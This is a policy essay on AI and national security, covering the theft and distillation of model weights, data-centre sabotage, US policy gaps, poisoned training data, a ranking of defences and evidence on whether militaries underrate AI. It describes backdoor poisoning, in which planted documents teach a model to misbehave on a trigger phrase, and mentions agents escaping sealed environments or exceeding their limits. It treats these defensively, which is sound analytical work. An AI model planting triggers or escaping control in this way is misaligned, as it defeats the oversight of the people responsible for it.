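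A company can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Transferring a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about three months at one megabit a second, which gives guards much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They are less effective on machines that serve the public, because these send out millions of legitimate answers every day and a thief could hide stolen data among them. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so companies need locks, searches and a rule that no one may handle weights alone.

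A developer can train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, without breaking into the rival's systems. The White House accused China in April 2026 of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to Government Executive. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its figures are right, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. This makes defence difficult, because a developer has to either spot connections between accounts that look innocent individually or give every customer less informative answers.

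Sabotage can be physical. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Air defences and spare transformers help against such attacks. An attacker could also tamper with the software that trains a model, and the owner might not notice for months. Keeping copies of the weights in several places protects against their destruction but gives thieves more places to steal them from. Encrypting the copies and storing the keys elsewhere reduces that added risk but does not remove it.

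American policy covers all these threats but requires little of the companies:

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Officials, including Hegseth and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), must work with companies to prevent theft and copying and to secure data centres | Whether companies have to adopt the results |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Agencies must run classified tests to decide which models count as "covered" because of their cyber abilities, and offer developers an early review | Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences |
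| Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act | The NSA must write guidance against theft and sabotage by foreign states | It is only guidance |
| Section 1513 of the same act | The Pentagon must write security standards for the AI it adopts and put them into contracts | Models that a company does not supply to the Pentagon |

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains the two sections of the defence act. Section 1513 is the only measure in the table with real force over suppliers, because a company that ignores it could lose military contracts. It is meant to protect the Pentagon from the risks of the AI it uses, so a developer could meet the standard for a finished product and still guard a more capable model in its laboratory badly. That gap matters because an unreleased model played the main part in the attack on Hugging Face.

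A stricter rule could require the strongest protection for any model above an agreed level of ability, starting early in training and even if nobody has bought it. Developers would object that this slows research, since engineers would need permission for experiments they now run freely. The delay would be easier to justify if the rule applied to a few of the most capable models rather than the whole industry.

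### Images, sensors and training data

All the other defences depend on accurate information. In 2021, to help people detect fake satellite images, researchers at the University of Washington used AI to make convincing ones that put the buildings of Seattle and Beijing onto the street plan of Tacoma, Washington. Since then, image generators have become much better and easier to use. A government could publish a false picture of a destroyed base to claim a victory, or of missiles leaving their shelters to start a panic.

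Intelligence agencies with their own satellites are fairly safe from forged satellite images, because they receive the images directly. Journalists, small countries and private researchers depend on commercial images that may pass through several intermediaries. Satellite operators can attach a digital signature when an image arrives from orbit, and changing even one pixel afterwards makes the signature invalid. Analysts can also buy an image of the same place from a second company or compare it with a radar image, so that a forger would have to fake the same thing in several unrelated sources.

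A signature proves where a picture came from, but an authentic photograph can still mislead if it shows an inflatable tank, a kind of decoy that armies used long before AI. Commercial operators have no general duty to sign their images, and a signature helps only if viewers check it. In a crisis, millions of people may see a false image before an agency issues a correction, so governments should agree beforehand on who will check images and how quickly the results will be published.

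Poisoned data is harder to find. An enemy plants documents that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a particular word or pattern, and then to make a mistake the enemy has chosen. A study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this may be easier than people had thought. About 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce nonsense when they saw a trigger phrase, even though the larger models had learned from far more text. Making a model produce nonsense is much simpler than making it overlook one kind of submarine, so the study does not show that such a subtle attack would work.

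Spot checks are a poor defence against poisoned training data. If 250 bad documents are hidden in a collection of 100 million, an inspector who reads 1,000 at random has a 0.25 per cent chance of finding one. Random inspection worked for missiles because a cheat needed many of them, whereas a poisoner needs very few documents. Intelligence agencies and suppliers can instead record where each batch of data came from, keep a trusted set of examples for testing, and compare models trained on different sources. Kraus notes that Congress has barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, which closes one possible route, but an American model trained on the open internet may also have been trained on an enemy's documents.

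### An order of priority

Planners who disagree about AI's future can still agree on defences that would be worth having in any case. The defences ranked highest here are those that help most whether AI turns out to be mainly a tool to field quickly, a threat to deterrence, a slow-moving technology or a danger no matter who owns it. The ranking is not based on cost or on the size of the threat under any single view.

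| Rank | Defence | Why it is useful under every view | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent nuclear warnings and more time to decide | Old software, new AI, an enemy or an accident could each cause a false alarm, and nobody can undo a launch | Against an attack that really does destroy the weapons |
| 2 | Alarms, repairs and backups on networks | Human hackers already exploit the same flaws, and escaped agents would too | Where owners cannot take old equipment out of service |
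| 3 | Disease detection, masks and DNA screening | Natural epidemics justify much of the cost even if AI adds little to the threat | Against a sudden chemical attack on civilians |
| 4 | Signed images and traceable data | Deception is older than AI, and every other defence needs sound information | Against real decoys, and against false pictures that people believe before anyone checks |
| 5 | Security for weights and data centres | It prevents theft, and some of it also helps keep an agent inside | Where a rival can soon build an equal model |

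The most debatable choice is to rank the security of model weights and data centres last. Someone who expects a small lead in AI to decide the balance of power would put the protection of weights first, since a theft would give a rival that lead within hours. Someone who expects AI to change military power slowly would think a thief gains much less, because an army would still have to adopt the stolen model and learn to use it. Protection against sabotage also conflicts with the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them, because that threat requires data centres to remain vulnerable. These disagreements don't affect the nuclear measures. However much AI changes, there is equally good reason to want a second, separate warning system, because the first may be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

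Network defence comes second, despite strong evidence of the threat, because it never ends. A new warning procedure can last for decades, but a repaired network may have new flaws after the next update. Planners should therefore fund network defence as a running cost, with enough technicians to install repairs, rather than as a programme that Congress pays for once. Biological defence, by contrast, relies on masks and laboratories that sit unused in most years, which budget officials tend to see as waste.

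## Whether military assessments give AI too little weight

Planners will fund these defences only if they think AI deserves the money, and many people who follow the technology closely believe that armed forces underrate it. This claim is hard to test because it can mean several things. Planners may write too little about AI, give it too little money and too few people, expect it to improve too slowly, or have no way to act on warnings. An institution can do well on one count and badly on another, for example by discussing AI throughout its strategy but having no defences against it.

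### Attention in official documents

The complaint that military assessments give AI too little weight is weakest if it means too little attention. In 2026 AI had its own heading in the American threat assessment, a strategy memo from the Defense Secretary, a presidential memorandum, and a committee that Congress had ordered to consider AGI. Few technologies get so much official attention in one year, though most of it concerns AI that American forces should have.

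Checking whether AI has changed what officials write about other subjects is a better test than counting mentions of AI, especially since the government began to call all AI "super intelligence". The public version of the 2026 threat assessment did badly on this test because its cyber pages left AI out, shortly before Mythos showed why AI belonged there.

### Money and staff

The best public evidence on staffing comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI", which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy enough for troops to adopt them quickly. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks for this work and put its central AI office in charge. Twenty-nine were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon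 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In February the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI.

That ratio exaggerates the shortage, because the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work on their own systems and the division mainly gives them guidance and training. But some of them seem to need more help than they get. GAO questioned ten officials building ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six had found risks in using their system in operations, four said its requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early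 stage, and ten are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, the three officials who did not know about monitoring would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to deal with the staff shortage. It had not done so by 22 October, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier. A stronger reason to doubt that it will is that the AI office's officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the office from the Deputy Secretary's supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline its work, while Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said it let the office work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).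 Both could be right if the office now delivers tools faster but leaves its safety posts empty.

The Pentagon also has trouble identifying who works on AI. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it would need more money to finish. The recommendation was still open in September 2025.

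The office that tests weapons in realistic conditions lost far more people. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and expected to save $300 million a year. Some of the staff later returned. Hegseth was not singling out AI, but AI-enabled weapons need such tests at least as much as other weapons, because their faults are harder to find by inspection.

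Public budget figures allow only a rough comparison between what the United States spends on using AI and what it spends on understanding a rival's AI or defending against it.

| Purpose | Public figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion in the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 | Much of it pays for aircraft and boats |
| Buying frontier AI | Up to $800 million in contracts with four companies | This is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may spend less |
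| Assessing rivals' AI | None | The government publishes totals for intelligence spending, with no breakdown by subject |
| Testing frontier models | $10 million a year for CAISSI, the civilian testing centre | It leaves out classified tests |
| Defending against attacks that use AI | None | Cyber budgets cover attack as well as defence, and intruders of every kind |

The Pentagon's request for autonomy is 1,340 times CAISSI's budget, but this is weak evidence of its priorities because drones cost far more than analysts. If an analyst costs $250,000 a year, including an office and equipment, 100 of them cost $25 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the autonomy request. A government could therefore take rivals' AI very seriously without spending enough on it to be noticeable in its accounts. The small savings from leaving seven safety posts empty are also a poor reason to do so.

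The public record shows that there is enough money for adopting AI but too few people to check the Pentagon's own AI. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the intelligence agencies have enough analysts studying China's AI.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

People inside the national security system may know more about AI than its budgets reflect. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study for the American research institute the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed 111 people, including current and former officials, retired generals and outside specialists. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, ending the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in.

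Asked where defences against AI threats fall short, 59 per cent of respondents named speed of response, 48 per cent laws and regulations, and 38 per cent coordination between government and companies. Seventy-two per cent put deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats, more than any other threat, followed by automated disinformation at 51 per cent. In military use, respondents worried most that AI would speed up operations beyond what commanders can control.

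The median respondent expected AGI, which the survey defined as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields, in 2032. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 per cent. Part of this spread may come from different readings of the question. Someone who counts a test agent that escapes its sealed environment should give a figure close to 100 per cent, whereas someone who imagines a system that nobody can shut down might say 5 per cent.

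About a quarter of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 at 10 per cent or more. Most gave a lower figure, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 34 of the 56 people (61 per cent) who gave usable answers to both questions. Those 34 people are less than a third of the full sample, and nine of them chose the same range for the expected and acceptable risk, so only 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

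Only 2 per cent of these practitioners saw no significant opportunity for AI in the armed forces, and 73 per cent chose cyber defence as one of its best uses. On the balance between speed and safety, 38 per cent wanted neither to come first, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Nearly all of them, 96 per cent, said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

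Smaller groups answered questions about their own fields. Of the 42 people in the cyber group, 81 per cent expected AI to improve every kind of defence on the list, yet 57 per cent thought it would favour attackers first. The danger they most often called critical was AI that finds flaws and turns them into attacks. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and about half said this would depend on how engineers had built the system. The 57 per cent is not clearly a majority view, because a random sample of 42 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

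In the nuclear group, also of 42, half thought the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, and 21 per cent were positive. Most feared mistaken recommendations from AI and officers who trust a computer too readily when time is short. They worried less about sabotage. On arms control, 72 per cent supported confidence-building measures and 62 per cent supported bans on particular uses. The specialists in chemical and biological weapons wanted AI most for spotting disease outbreaks, and warned that it is making misuse easier more quickly than defences can improve.

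### How far the survey can be trusted

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. In the main sample, 87 per cent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or more. Among all those invited, the share would be 28 per cent if everyone who did not take part would have given a lower figure, and 96 per cent if they would all have given 10 per cent or more. Either extreme is very unlikely, but the true share cannot be determined from the survey. The foreword wrongly describes the sample size as a protection against bias. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for who chooses to answer.

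The respondents also knew more about AI than most planners do. Ninety-three per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Technology or technology policy was the most common field of expertise, at 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for defence and weapons. An official who chooses between destroyers and missiles might have answered quite differently. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey does not measure opinion in other countries.

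The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the results, such as the low estimates for extinction, do not help the campaign. The sponsor could have had more influence on the questions. One question asked people to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found near-universal agreement in the open answers that the community underestimates the pace of progress. Because the question assumed there was a gap, the fact that so many people described the same one is stronger evidence than the fact that they named one at all.

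The survey therefore shows that many experienced people who work on AI inside or near the American government think their institutions are too slow, but it cannot establish that they are right.

### The record of forecasters

A forecaster's record is better evidence than a colleague's opinion, but intelligence agencies do not publish scores for their predictions about AI. The nearest substitute is the work of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events and helped design the survey. In 2022 it held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Both groups forecast when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of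 this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent.

A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Because one bad score can be bad luck, it helps to include the tournament's three other questions about AI test results. Across all four, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. This is closer to one mistake than to four, because the same advances in language models produced all the results.

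In 2026 the institute reported that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Its panel thought AGI more likely than not this century, and its median date, if AGI comes, was 2050. The practitioners' median was 2032, 18 years earlier. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to beat most skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The practitioners' definition is different, but probably not different enough to explain the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they are close only to the dates in the two sources the paper cites, not to this panel's. If the panel is underestimating progress towards AGI, as its record suggests, the practitioners may be nearer the truth.

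No one took part in the tournament as a military forecaster. Intelligence analysts may have seen secret models, or may know less about AI than the tournament's experts did. The questions were also about test scores, and a forecaster who underestimates AI's scores could still overestimate what it will do for an army, because reorganising an army takes much longer than training a model.

Military forecasters have made errors of this kind about other technologies. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The analysts understood the weapon, which their own country had built, but misjudged how fast a determined rival could follow with help from its spies.

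### Acting on a warning

The 1949 forecast was wrong by almost four years, but the mistake did less harm than it might have because the United States had not relied on the forecast. Two years earlier Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, and by 1949 the Air Force was flying aircraft with filters that collected dust from the upper air. One aircraft picked up radioactive particles near the Soviet coast on 3 September, five days after the test. Scientists confirmed the source, and President Truman told the public on 23 September, less than four weeks after the test.

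Many practitioners think AI has no equivalent arrangement. In open answers to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, they said the government has no threshold or procedure for deciding how to respond to signs that people are losing control of AI. Respondents were also split on whether reliable warnings would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

GAO's findings support the same conclusion on a smaller scale. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where its components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Military Times reports that four components had difficulties during those months that more cooperation could have eased. The council still had no charter setting how often it must meet, so it could stop meeting again without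 breaking a rule. If three of ten project officials do not know whether anyone will monitor their systems, some faults may produce no warning.

The government's response to the break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence on the other side. The White House reached an accord with the main companies 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and set up a task force five days later, which is fast for Washington. But the accord is voluntary, and the task force's report is not due until about 211 days after the disclosure. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have more than tripled by then.

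A government that gave warnings enough weight would decide its response in advance. For example, once anyone can download a model able to carry out a complete attack on a company network, a named official might have one week to order federal agencies to isolate their oldest equipment. Such a rule would cost little to write and would not require agreement about AGI. No such rule has been published, which is the strongest evidence that military and security institutions give AI too little weight, although some may exist in secret.

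### Near-term tools and later systems

Planners can also give a technology too much weight. From 1967 the US Air Force scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. Computers at a base in Thailand turned the sensors' signals into targets for aircraft. The system, called Igloo White, reportedly cost about a billion dollars a year. In the dry season of 1970 to 1971, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 16,000 trucks, but the CIA thought North Vietnam had only about 6,000. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the south with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail.

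The Air Force had measured what its system produced but had too little evidence of what it achieved. People could easily make the same mistake with the figures the Pentagon publishes for its AI tools, such as users per week and targets per hour. But dismissing the whole idea in 1971 would also have been wrong. Twenty years later, American forces used much better sensors, computers and guided bombs to destroy a large part of Iraq's army in about six weeks.

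Some practitioners see the same pattern in AI. One told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. Others complained about unreliable language models, while many warned that planners have not grasped how quickly the models improve. These views are consistent if planners overrate today's tools and underrate the systems that will follow. The evidence that they overrate today's tools is reasonably good, because the Pentagon has published so little about what its widely used tools achieve. It is less certain that they underrate future systems, because that claim rests on the forecasters' record and on trends that may not last. A minority of practitioners also think discussion of AGI is a distraction that companies encourage to attract investment.

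The two errors need separate corrections. A commander who trusts a targeting program too much can strike the wrong building this year, and a ministry that expects little from later models will start its defences too late. Simply giving AI more weight, or less, would make one of these errors worse. Controlled trials of today's tools would help with the first. For the second, planners need scenarios involving AI much better than today's, whether held by a rival or by nobody in particular.

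How much to spend on the second depends on the odds of a disaster, but less than the arguments about those odds suggest. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the country $1 trillion, and a staff of 100 preparing for it would reduce the damage by 1 per cent. At $25 million a year, the staff would cost $250 million over ten years, which would be worth spending if the chance of the disaster in that time were above 2.5 per cent. A measure that cost $20 billion and reduced the damage by a tenth, such as holding back a whole class of weapons until better tests exist, would be worth it only if the chance were above 20 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent should therefore both hire the staff, and would disagree only about whether to hold back the weapons.
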